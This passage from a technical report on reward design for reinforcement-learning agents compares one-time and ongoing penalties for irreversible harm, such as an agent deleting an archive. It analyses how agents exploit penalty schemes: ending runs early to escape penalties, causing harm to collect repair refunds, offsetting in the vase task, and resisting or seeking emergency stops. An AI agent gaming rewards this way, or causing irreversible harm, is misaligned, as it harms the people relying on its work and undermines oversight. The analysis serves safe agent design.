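Discounting gives the agent a reason to postpone harm. At γ = 0.99, an agent that can't save the archive will give up nearly 50 in task reward to delay a penalty of 100 by 69 steps. The ongoing penalty creates the same incentive, since the agent avoids 69 steps of it. The delay is worthwhile if people are using the archive in the meantime, but if nobody will need it until next year, the agent gives up that reward without benefiting anyone.

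*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a system that scores 1 for reaching a safe region, discounted by a factor β for each step it takes. Arriving after N steps scores βᴺ, so the score depends on speed as well as safety, though the effect of speed disappears as β approaches 1. *RECREG* (2026) uses "eventual discounting", which applies the discount only on steps that violate the safety rule. The penalty for a first violation is therefore the same at step 500 as at step 5, so the agent gains nothing by postponing it. The paper proves that the optimal policy is as safe as the environment permits.

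Sometimes the agent only hastens a loss that would have happened anyway. Suppose the archive's disk will fail in 50 steps unless someone intervenes. If the agent deletes the archive now, the ongoing penalty applies for 50 more steps, which adds a present value of 39.5. A one-time penalty gives the same result if the designer applies it whenever the archive disappears, whatever the cause, because the agent then receives a penalty of 100 now instead of a later one worth 60.5 today.

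Penalising the agent only for losses it causes, as many designers prefer to do, gives it no reason to copy the archive to a healthy disk. Deleting the archive incurs a penalty of 100, which overstates the damage, while letting the disk fail incurs none. Penalising every loss gives the agent a reason to make the copy, but it also penalises the agent for failures it couldn't have prevented. Those unavoidable penalties make the training signal noisier, but they don't affect which policy is best.

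### Asking whether anyone would accept the price

A formula can give the penalty that would produce a certain behaviour, but the designer still has to judge whether the resulting trade-offs are acceptable, and people rarely have an intuition for whether a penalty of 100 is large. One way to check is to work out what choices the reward implies. A penalty of 100 makes the archive worth 100 steps of perfectly running servers. If a step lasts a minute, the agent will trade the archive for an hour and forty minutes of uptime.

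Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on autonomous driving closely and calculated returns for the nine that gave enough detail. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher return.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher on average than driving. The same calculation works whenever a gamble can end better or worse than doing nothing. If success scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, driving scores higher on average as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. They converted these figures into kilometres per collision and compared them with accident statistics. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American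 driver aged 16 or 17 would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

One objection to a realistic collision penalty is that it would stop a beginner from learning. An agent that still crashes constantly would learn to stay parked, which is the right choice at its skill level. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They object to leaving the penalty at the beginner's level.

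More recent driving rewards raise the same questions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for reaching the destination, −10 for hitting a vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road. If staying parked scores 0, these figures alone make a trip worthwhile unless the chance of hitting a pedestrian is above 62%. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision, which puts the limit at 67%. Both rewards also include terms for things like speed and smoothness, so the full trade-offs will be different, but it still seems unlikely that anyone would choose these numbers after doing this calculation.

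Researchers still often set the penalty by trial and error. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trains therapy chatbots, tried safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 on top of a score for therapeutic skill. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43, while the two largest penalties often destabilised training. The researchers settled on 0.1. This is a reasonable way to find a penalty that trains well, but it doesn't show that 0.1 reflects how bad a violation is. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) instead draws each simulated driver's collision penalty at random, from 0 to 1 before an increase for speed, and gives the driver that number as an input. This was meant to produce a varied population of drivers, but it could also let an operator adjust the penalty after training.

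Knox also contributed to a successor to the audit, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025). It scores a reward function and its discount factor together by how well they reproduce a person's rankings of outcomes, including risky ones. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change this score when the run never ends and all the outcomes share the same starting conditions, so the two penalty schemes would then score the same.

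For the archive, a designer could ask whether people would accept a 1%, 3% or 10% chance of losing it for a gain of 5. If they refuse all three, a penalty of 100 matches their answer only for the 10% risk and scores −0.33. Any penalty above 500 scores 1. The answers therefore set a minimum of 500 for the penalty, and only questions about smaller risks would raise it.

The evidence that such scores help designers comes from two small studies. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions, and seeing the score made them pick good ones 41% more often. In the second, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 tuned eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained on rewards from designers who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for designers who didn't see it. Each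 group had only five or six people, so the size of that gain is very uncertain.

### Limiting the risk instead of pricing it

A designer may know that the agent should have at most a 1% chance of destroying the archive without knowing what the archive is worth in units of uptime. Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest reward within such a limit. Many of its algorithms use a penalty internally, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. A limit on the total chance also rules out taking all hundred shortcuts described earlier, because the first would use up the whole allowance.

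Massiani and colleagues show that a fixed penalty can't always produce the same behavior as a limit on the probability of harm. Their argument also applies to a single shortcut worth 5 with a 5% chance of destroying the archive. If the chance of destruction is limited to 1%, the best policy takes the shortcut at random one time in five. But an agent trained with a penalty always takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 100 and never takes it if the penalty is above 100. At exactly 100, every policy is equally good, including always taking the shortcut. If the limit is zero, a large enough penalty gives the same result as the constraint.

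A zero limit gives the algorithm no basis for choosing between policies when none of them can meet it. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a worst-case limit, treats the limit as a penalty that grows towards infinity. If some policy can comply and still earn a finite return, the best policy never breaks the limit. If none can, every policy scores minus infinity, whereas a large finite penalty would still favour the policy with the lowest risk.

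Nangue Tasse and colleagues defend penalties on the practical ground that a constraint requires the designer to specify a cost and a limit, which may be no easier than choosing a good reward. In a simulated navigation task where any collision ended the run, they set the limit for two constrained algorithms to zero, but both still collided often. The same kind of learner with their estimated penalty collided far less, but it also earned less reward.

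*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) also criticizes constrained methods for performing poorly when the limit is badly tuned. It instead combines SMBPO's penalty with a reduction in task reward as the estimated danger rises. Across seven simulated robot tasks, this method had considerably fewer accidents than six others, with competitive or higher returns. The designer still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, because an "aggressiveness" setting trades safety against performance.

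A constraint also has to define the quantity it limits, which can treat harm as a one-time or an ongoing penalty. Thomas and colleagues add 1 for each harmful state, without discounting, and end the episode at the first one. The total is therefore 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of ever entering a harmful state. Honari and colleagues use two definitions in the same paper. Their danger estimate stops counting at the first harmful state, while their overall safety objective adds a discounted 1 for every step spent in a harmful state.

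For a lasting harm, such as the permanent loss of an archive, limiting the chance of the harm permits very different risks from limiting the discounted time spent in the harmed state. Suppose the designer sets the limit at 0.01. If it applies to the chance of ever losing the archive, the agent may run a 1% risk, whenever the loss would occur. If it applies to discounted time without the archive at γ = 0.99, a loss on the first step counts as 100, so the agent may run a risk of only 0.01%. A loss after 500 steps counts as 0.66, so the permitted risk rises to 1.5%. Limiting time makes sense for an outage, which does more damage the longer it lasts. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of losing the archive should limit that chance directly.

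## Deadlines, early endings and long-run averages

An ongoing penalty of 1 per step matches a one-time penalty of 100 only if it continues forever, but most runs stop. A run can stop at a deadline, when the harm happens, or when the agent decides to finish. Each ending cuts off the remaining per-step penalties but leaves a one-time penalty unchanged.

### Harm shortly before a deadline

Suppose n steps remain, counting the harmful step itself. The ongoing charges then have a present value of c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), or simply nc without discounting (γ = 1). For c = 1:

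| Steps left | Ongoing cost, γ = 0.99 | Ongoing cost, γ = 1 | One-time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 99 | 500 | 100 |

If a shortcut gains 5 immediately, an agent facing the one-time penalty accepts up to a 5% chance of destroying the archive, however much time is left. Under the ongoing penalty at γ = 0.99, it accepts up to 5% with 500 steps left, 8% with 100 and 52% with 10. With five or fewer steps left, the penalties total less than 5, so the agent takes the shortcut even if it is certain to destroy the archive. Without discounting, the acceptable risk rises from 1% with 500 steps left to 50% with 10, so the agent does best by leaving dangerous jobs until the end.

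*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it earns nothing. It can jump, for a reward of 1, into a trap where it loses 1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait and jump on the last step, when no losses can follow. A one-time penalty above 1 for jumping would remove the incentive.

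Trained agents do behave like this. In a task called Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for moving forward, and the run ends if it falls. When Pardo and colleagues let the agent see how many of its 300 steps remained, it learned to dive forward just before the end. The dive gained distance, and the fall didn't reduce its reward because the run was ending anyway.

Hiding the time from the agent is a poor remedy, because two situations that look identical to it can then have very different returns. On several standard control tasks without discounting, this made training diverge. The agent may also be able to infer the time from other clues, such as how far it has travelled.

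A small penalty for late harm is sometimes correct. If the company will scrap the archive at step 500, losing it at step 495 loses only a few steps of use, and an ongoing penalty reflects that. A one-time penalty should therefore shrink as the deadline approaches. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) summarises Devlin and Kudenko's result that the conversion still works with a potential that depends on time. The potential after the harm becomes −c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), where n is now the number of steps remaining. The resulting one-time penalty is 99 with 500 steps left and 9.6 with 10, as in the table.

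### Terminal potentials and the closing charge

When people will need the archive after the run, the low penalty for harm late in the run has to be corrected. The size of the correction comes from the boundary term γᵀΦ(s_T), the part of the shaping sum left over when a run stops after T steps. The agent's actions help determine the last state, so this term can change which policy is best.

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the first ending, which is worse, whenever γ is above about 0.1.

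Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the added reward on the last step, but found that this wasn't enough. In the archive example, the penalty would then be 1 for harm on the last step and about 101 for harm one step earlier. The standard remedy, which does work, is to set the potential to zero wherever the run stops, including at a time limit. The same state keeps its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of a run.

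This rule preserves the best policy for the original reward, but that policy may not be the one the designer wants. If the original reward is an ongoing penalty that stops at the deadline, its best policy gives little weight to late harm, and so will the best policy under the converted penalty. Suppose the agent destroys the archive with ten steps left. On the last step, the ongoing penalty is −1 and the added term is 0.99 × 0 + 100, so the agent gets 99 back.

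| Scheme (γ = 0.99, ten steps left) | Harmful step | Steps between | Last step | Present value at the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing cost | −1 | −1 | −1 | −9.6 |
| One-time penalty, terminal potential 0 | −100 | 0 | +99 | −9.6 |
| One-time penalty, nothing at the end | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Ongoing cost with closing charge | −1 | −1 | −100 | −100 |

The last row shows the correction for harm that outlasts the run. If the harm flag is 1 when the run stops, the designer subtracts a closing charge of γc/(1 − γ) from the last reward, which is 99 for the archive. This replaces the charges that would have come later and makes the ongoing penalty equivalent to a single penalty of 100 at the time of the harm, whenever that is. In the six-step run from the start of the report, the closing charge changes the last reward from 0 to −99 and the return from 1.50 to −92.65, the same return as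 under the one-time penalty.

Without discounting, γc/(1 − γ) has no finite value, so the designer has to set the closing penalty another way. For the total to match a one-time penalty of C, the closing penalty must be C − kc, where k is the number of times the agent has already received the ongoing penalty c. With C = 100 and c = 1, an agent that has been penalized 30 times receives a closing penalty of 70. After more than 100 penalties, C − kc is negative and the agent is rewarded instead, so C should be at least c times the length of the longest run.

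Alternatively, the designer can estimate the number of steps, M, for which the loss will matter after the run ends, and set the closing charge to cM. Earlier harm then receives a larger total penalty than later harm, which makes sense if people would have been using the archive in the meantime. With c = 1 and M = 1,000, the total penalty is 1,001 for a loss on the last step and 1,100 for a loss 100 steps from the end.

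Making the runs very long only partly solves these problems. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, derive how long a run must be for a shaped reward to have the same best policy as the endless task. For the archive at γ = 0.99, if the best policy beats the runner-up by 1, their formula gives about 570 steps. At γ = 0.999, it gives about 8,000. However, this guarantee measures returns from the start of the run, where the last few steps count for almost nothing. An agent that reaches those steps under a plain ongoing penalty still loses little reward by causing harm.

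If the run has a fixed length, the closing charge doesn't distort what the agent does after an irreparable loss. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, show that shaping is safe as long as the expected boundary term, minus the current potential, doesn't depend on the agent's next action. Once the archive is permanently lost, the charge at the end is the same whatever the agent does with the servers. Before the loss, the charge does depend on the agent's actions, so it deters the agent from losing the archive.

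### When the harm ends the episode

Designers often end an episode as soon as something goes badly wrong. An ongoing penalty of 1 per step then applies only once, so the harm incurs a total penalty of 1 instead of the intended 100.

An agent whose episode ends early also loses its future task reward, and sometimes that is enough to deter it. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ends the episode when a character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. Ending the episode also helps training, because much of the early data would otherwise show characters struggling on the ground.

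How well this works depends on the task reward the agent would have earned on later steps. If the servers would have earned it 1 on every later step, the agent loses 99 in task reward when the run ends, and the one-time penalty of 1 brings the total loss to 100. If they would have earned only 0.1 per step, the total is 10.9. If the agent expected to lose reward on most later steps, ending the run would spare it those losses.

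*DSSE* (2023), a simulated search by a swarm of drones, gives a drone −1,000 for failing to find its target and −2,000 for a collision. The collision penalty is larger because drones would otherwise learn to crash to avoid the penalty for failing.

A robot-arm experiment may show an agent ending episodes early to avoid ongoing penalties. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained an arm to reach a goal past two pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, one version of the agent came to collide every time. The arm lost reward at each step for its distance from the goal and for the time taken, so a collision would have stopped those losses. Hao describes the result as a failure to learn and doesn't test whether the incentive to end the episode early caused it. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through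 the pillars but received a penalty for each step inside them.

A designer who still wants harm to end the episode can add the closing penalty of 99 to that step's penalty of 1, for a total of 100. The agent also loses its future task reward, so it has a stronger reason to avoid the harm than an agent that keeps working afterward.

### Leaving to escape the cost

An agent that can end the run, by shutting down or declaring its task finished, can do so to stop an ongoing penalty. Suppose the archive is gone and the agent receives 0.5 per step for looking after the servers. Continuing yields 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on every step, with a present value of −50, while ending the run yields 0, so the agent ends the run and leaves the servers unattended.

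Being able to exit also weakens the deterrent against causing the harm. An agent that plans to leave immediately afterwards expects to lose 1 to the penalty and 49.5 in future task reward, a total of 50.5 instead of 100. Under the one-time penalty, staying is still worth 0.5 per step after the harm, so the agent has no reason to leave.

The clearest evidence on early exit comes from imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for behaving like an expert. Some methods produce rewards that are always negative. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) isolated the effect of such rewards by giving agents a constant reward of about −0.69 per step, so that an agent could change its return only by ending the run sooner or later.

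In one small grid world, the agent had to open a red door, but opening any of four doors ended the run. The agent went for the nearest door. Jena and colleagues report a 38% success rate in their results table but 25% in their discussion, which is about what chance would give. The agent never succeeded in another task, where it had to open a red door before a blue one and opening the blue door ended the run. With a constant positive reward, agents failed at all five tasks because they kept the run going until the time limit.

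A reward that depends on the agent's behaviour can overcome much of this bias. Jena and colleagues tested the usual negative reward, which is less negative when the agent resembles the expert, and success on the four-door task rose to 93%. A version that could be positive or negative reached 97%. Each figure comes from three training runs, so the gap between them is less convincing than the failures under constant reward.

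Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, observed early exit in imitation learning too, and dealt with it by letting rewards continue after the end. If each step in the absorbing state is worth r, this adds γr/(1 − γ) to the last reward, which is the closing charge of 99 when γ = 0.99 and r = −1. They found that adding this total directly was "much less stable" than letting the algorithm learn the absorbing state's value step by step. Their r was an estimate that kept changing during training, and the formula multiplies every change by 99. Fixing c in advance avoids that source of instability, although the single large reward may still be hard to learn from.

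The penalty also has to depend on the harm flag, not just on the run having ended. Kostrikov and colleagues' method uses one absorbing state for every kind of ending. When Jena and colleagues tried a version of it on the four-door task, it succeeded only 26% of the time, which they attribute to its treating all the doors alike. The archive agent should receive no penalty if it finishes with the archive intact and a penalty of 99 if it finishes without it.

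*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple test for faulty handling of endings. An agent can move back and forth between two states until the time limit, or enter a third state that ends the run. It should keep moving if every step gives a reward of +1, and end the run at once if every step gives −1. An algorithm that behaves the same way in both versions is biased towards ending or prolonging runs, and this bias would distort an ongoing penalty in the same direction.

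An agent can also lose less reward by waiting for the time limit than by finishing its task. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians lose reward for the energy they use. Walking at the most efficient speed uses twice as much energy per second as standing, so if the time limit is less than twice the walking time, the best policy is to stand still until it expires. The paper proposes an extra one-time penalty at the end for any pedestrian who hasn't arrived.

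### Time limits that are not real endings

Sometimes the task has no deadline, and the run stops only because training works better with frequent resets. The servers may need looking after for years while each training run lasts 200 steps. Treating the time limit as a real ending then teaches the agent that nothing after step 200 matters.

The standard solution relies on bootstrapping, which means using the algorithm's own estimate of future return in place of rewards it hasn't seen. The learning target, introduced earlier with PAINT, then takes one of two forms:

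- At a real ending, the target is the last reward, r.
- Otherwise, including at a time limit, it is r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

Suppose a run reaches its time limit with the archive destroyed. Counting only the penalties, the correct estimate for a destroyed archive is −100, so the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. If the algorithm wrongly treats the time limit as a real ending, the target is −1. Bootstrapping therefore already includes the closing charge of 99, and a designer who uses it shouldn't add the charge again.

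If the agent can't observe the time step, the mistake affects its estimates throughout the run. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps and the archive is already gone at the start. One target in a hundred leaves out future penalties, so the estimate settles at −1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about −50, half the correct value of −100. With runs of 1,000 steps, the estimate is about −91.

Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at time limits on simulated robots. A Hopper agent trained on 200-step runs learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a task that involved pushing a cube to one target after another, an agent trained this way on 50-step runs far outperformed the standard method over 1,000 steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements on walking and running tasks, especially those where agents often reached the time limit.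 It notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it.

These experiments measured task performance. The method is harder to apply to a rare harm. If the agent hardly ever destroys the archive in training, its value estimate for a destroyed archive may be badly wrong, and bootstrapping spreads the error to other estimates. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states to make such estimates reliable, which here would mean starting some runs with the archive already destroyed. With a one-time penalty, the agent doesn't have to estimate future penalties for the harm, though it still needs bootstrapping for the task reward.

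The same question arises when a person stops the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft, with an emergency stop for bad behaviour. In one test they gave no reward or penalty for being stopped, so the agent should have kept its original policy. But the algorithm treated each stop as a true end of the episode, so the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its landing success rate collapsed.

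That agent avoided being stopped because stopping removed rewards it could have earned. An agent under an ongoing penalty might have the opposite incentive. With the archive gone and only negative rewards ahead, it would gain by getting someone to stop it. Pronovost and colleagues keep γV(s′) in the target when a stop occurs, so if the value estimate is accurate, the agent neither gains nor loses future reward by being stopped.

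### Long-run average reward

For tasks that continue indefinitely, a designer can train the agent to maximise its average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. A one-time penalty of 100 lowers that average by 1 over 100 steps, by 0.0001 over a million, and by nothing in the limit, while an ongoing penalty of 1 per step lowers it by 1 however long the task runs.

*Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) states that any finite cost the system incurs before settling into its long-run pattern becomes negligible. Under a one-time penalty, an agent that maximises the average will therefore destroy the archive to make the servers faster by 0.001 per step, even if the penalty is a million. Under the ongoing cost, the agent will refuse any lasting improvement smaller than 1 per step if refusing keeps the archive safe.

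A second criterion, called bias, restores some of the one-time penalty's effect. It adds up the differences between each reward and the long-run average, so it includes temporary costs that the average leaves out. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) presents it as a remedy for that omission. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, developed a learning algorithm that first maximises the average and then the bias.

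In the archive example, clearing the disk carefully and deleting the volume both lead to a long-run average reward of 1. Careful clearing loses 0.5 on each of two steps, so its bias is lower by 1. Deleting the volume lowers the bias by 100 times the chance of destroying the archive, so the agent deletes the volume only if that chance is below 1%. But bias only breaks ties between equal averages, so the agent would still destroy the archive for a permanent gain of 0.001 per step.

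An ongoing penalty can also fail to discourage the loss when the agent optimizes its long-run average reward. If every available policy carries some small risk of losing the archive on each step, the archive will eventually be lost. A careful policy might keep it for 10,000 steps and a reckless one for 100, but both have the same long-run average penalty of 1 per step. The agent has a reason to preserve the archive for longer only if its objective takes account of the bias or uses a discounted return.

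### What this means for language-model agents

Language-model agents are usually trained on finite runs, often without discounting. In GRPO, a widely used method that DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. In its common form, each attempt gets one score at the end. An attempt stops when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a length limit. Leading companies publish little about their settings, so it's hard to say how closely they follow this pattern.

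The typical case is therefore a deadline with γ = 1 and an agent that can leave early. Suppose a run allows 100 commands, each counting as one step, and the ongoing penalty is 1 per step. If the agent destroys an archive while tidying up on its second-to-last command, the penalty totals only 2. If it destroys the archive on command 20 and needs 60 more commands to earn a reward of 50, it does better to declare itself finished and give up on the task, because continuing would add 60 in penalties.

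A one-time penalty is simpler here. Since there is no discounting, the designer can subtract C from the final score if the archive is missing at the end, regardless of when it disappeared. If the agent has restored it by then, nothing is subtracted, which is equivalent to a full refund. The check should also cover attempts that hit the length limit. GRPO doesn't estimate the value of the last state, so it can't use bootstrapping to account for harm that continues after the attempt stops.

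## What the agent does after the harm: repair, offsetting and repetition

People can often undo a harm that looked irreversible, but it may take time or money. Railway recovered the PocketOS database two days after the agent deleted it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents' actions, defines an action as having side effects if, compared with doing nothing, it changes something outside the agent and the agent can't freely reverse the change by itself within agreed limits on time and cost. Repairing a harm can exceed those limits and still be worthwhile, so it matters what each penalty encourages the agent to do once the harm flag is 1.

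### When repair is worth its cost

Suppose, as before, that the agent loses 20 in task reward if it recovers the archive. It will recover the archive under an ongoing penalty or with a refund of 100, but not under a one-time penalty with no refund. Similarly, a factory that has paid once for all its future pollution, like the cement plant in the 1970 New York case Boomer v. Atlantic Cement, can't reduce that payment by polluting less.

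If recovery might fail, the agent should attempt it whenever the chance of success is above 20%. When there is a deadline and a plain ongoing penalty, recovery is worthwhile only if at least 23 steps remain, because only then do the remaining penalties add up to more than 20. Adding a final penalty for harm that persists after the run ends removes this cut-off.

Recovery may also be incomplete, as it was at first for PocketOS. A designer can replace the harm flag with a per-step cost k(s) that depends on how much is missing. The equivalent one-time penalty on a step from s to s′ is then

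(k(s′) − k(s))/(1 − γ)

and a negative result is a refund. If the agent recovers everything except the last week of the archive, and the designer values that week at 0.05 per step, k falls from 1 to 0.05 and the refund is 95.

An agent can respond usefully to a harm without repairing it. After deleting the archive, the agent should tell its owner and stop writing to the disk, so that someone else might recover the data. Neither penalty rewards these actions unless they change the flag. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) describes the same problem in agents trained to follow rules. Once such an agent has broken a rule, it may receive the same punishment for two follow-up actions, even though one is clearly better.

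A separate penalty for failing to make amends can lead an agent to make them. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) trained an agent to play a merchant in a simple game, crossing a map and collecting wood and ore to sell. The merchant lost 5 points for entering an area with bandits and another 120 if it didn't hand over its goods when they attacked. When the game forced it through one such area, it handed over its goods.

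Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, tried a similar rule in Pac-Man. The agent was supposed to avoid eating ghosts, but a conflicting rule required it to eat one early on. After eating a ghost, it had to make amends by standing still for a turn. An agent trained without penalties failed to do this 3.4 times per game. An agent trained with penalties still ate a ghost in most games, but its average number of missed amends was 0.0. Standing still for a turn is easy, so the experiment is weak evidence about harder repairs.

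For the archive, a designer could subtract 20 from the agent's reward when the data disappears and another 80 if the agent hasn't restored it within a set time. The agent would then have a reason to repair the damage without receiving a positive reward for doing so.

### Refunds that are too large

If repair earns a positive reward, the agent can gain by causing the harm and then repairing it. The table shows the results for a penalty of 100 and γ = 0.99 when the agent destroys the archive and restores it one step later. The last column leaves out any reward the agent gives up to make the repair.

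| Refund | Agent repairs if the cost is below | Net value of harm and repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 50 | 50 | −50.5 |
| 100 | 100 | −1 |
| 110 | 110 | +8.9 |

With a refund of 100, the agent loses 1 each time it deletes and restores the archive, which is the ongoing penalty for one step without it. With a refund of 110, it gains 8.9 each time. Repeating this cycle forever is worth about 447, over four times what the agent could earn by keeping the servers running perfectly. If each repair reduces the agent's reward by 20, the agent gains from the cycle only when the refund is above about 121. But an agent that copies the archive before deleting it can restore it with almost no loss of reward, so the designer shouldn't rely on that loss to prevent the cycle.

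If the refund includes interest, so that an agent that repairs the damage ends up no worse off, the agent can take the archive away from people for ten steps with no net penalty. The refund after ten steps would be 110.6, which, after discounting, exactly cancels the original penalty. Without discounting, a refund of 100 has the same effect, as happens when a language-model agent is scored only on whether the archive exists at the end. A designer who cares about the interruption can subtract 1 for each step that the archive was missing.

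Another loop arises when penalties depend on who caused the harm but refunds do not. Suppose the designer penalises the agent only for archives it destroys itself, but gives it a refund for any archive it restores. The agent can then gain reward by getting someone else to delete an archive and restoring it. Penalties and refunds should therefore cover the same events.

The bicycle agent in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* found a loop of this kind. By riding in circles, it could collect its reward for approaching the goal again on each lap. Forbes and colleagues mention a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a racing agent that circled through the same targets and never completed the lap. In the archive example,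 each deletion gives the agent another chance to earn the refund.

Rewarding the agent for every step on which the archive is intact can also lead it to prolong its run. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan found that agents rewarded for obeying rules did this to collect more reward. In a small worked example with γ = 0.9, a merchant could stay among bandits and earn the reward each time it made a hopeless attempt to escape. The reward had to be above 103 per step to stop the merchant from cutting wood, which was forbidden, but below 60 to make it leave and finish its journey. No reward met both conditions, so the researchers penalised violations instead.

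### Putting the vase back on the belt

An ongoing penalty encourages the agent to return the world to whatever condition stops the penalty. This is useful when that condition is an intact archive. But some researchers have tried to discourage side effects without listing the possible harms, by penalising any departure from a reference state, and that state can be worse than what the agent has achieved.

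Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested penalties of this kind in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. On every step they subtracted β × d from the reward, where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline state and β sets the penalty's strength. They compared three baselines and three measures of deviation.

The measures build on reachability, which is 1 for a state the agent is already in, lower for a state that takes longer to reach, and 0 for one it can never reach. (Without discounting, any state that the agent is certain to be able to reach scores 1.)

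- Unreachability is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state.
- Relative reachability looks at every possible state and averages how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline.
- Attainable utility averages how much the agent's best possible return has changed under a collection of other reward functions.

In the vase task, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each run lasts 20 steps. Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple Q-learning agent with each penalty for 10,000 episodes. They tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300, kept the best, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled performance so that 1 was the best behaviour and 0 meant the vase broke.

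An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Several penalties lowered the score to 0 when they used the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward of 50, and put the vase back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent was penalized on every step until the vase broke. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior offsetting.

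| Baseline | Comparison state | Vase task | Sushi task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the run began | Vase stays safe | Agent takes the dish under two of the three measures |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Agent puts the vase back under most versions of the penalty | Agent leaves the dish alone |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Vase stays safe | Agent leaves the dish alone |

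The sushi task tests for a different fault. A belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it arrives. Under the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a deviation no matter who ate it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. An archive agent that is penalized for every loss, whatever the cause, could have a similar reason to stop the owner from deliberately deleting old records.

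Two of the eight penalties tested with the inaction baseline reliably avoided offsetting, and both counted only irreversible changes. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. A penalty restricted to irreversible harms is therefore less likely to cause offsetting than a general penalty on change.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise baseline as a remedy. It compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing on that step. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, on the step that earns the reward. After that, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so leaving it alone brings no further penalty. All the stepwise penalties did well on the vase task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts the same baseline, partly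 to avoid penalising one action several times.

The inaction baseline works like an ongoing penalty, or like a one-time penalty that the agent can cancel by reversing the change. The stepwise baseline works like a one-time penalty that the agent can't cancel. This removes the agent's reason to break the vase again, but it would also give the agent no reason to restore an archive.

### Harms that arrive later

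Penalizing a change only once can miss a delayed harm altogether. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the end of that step. When the vase breaks later, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that later step, so the stepwise comparison shows no difference.

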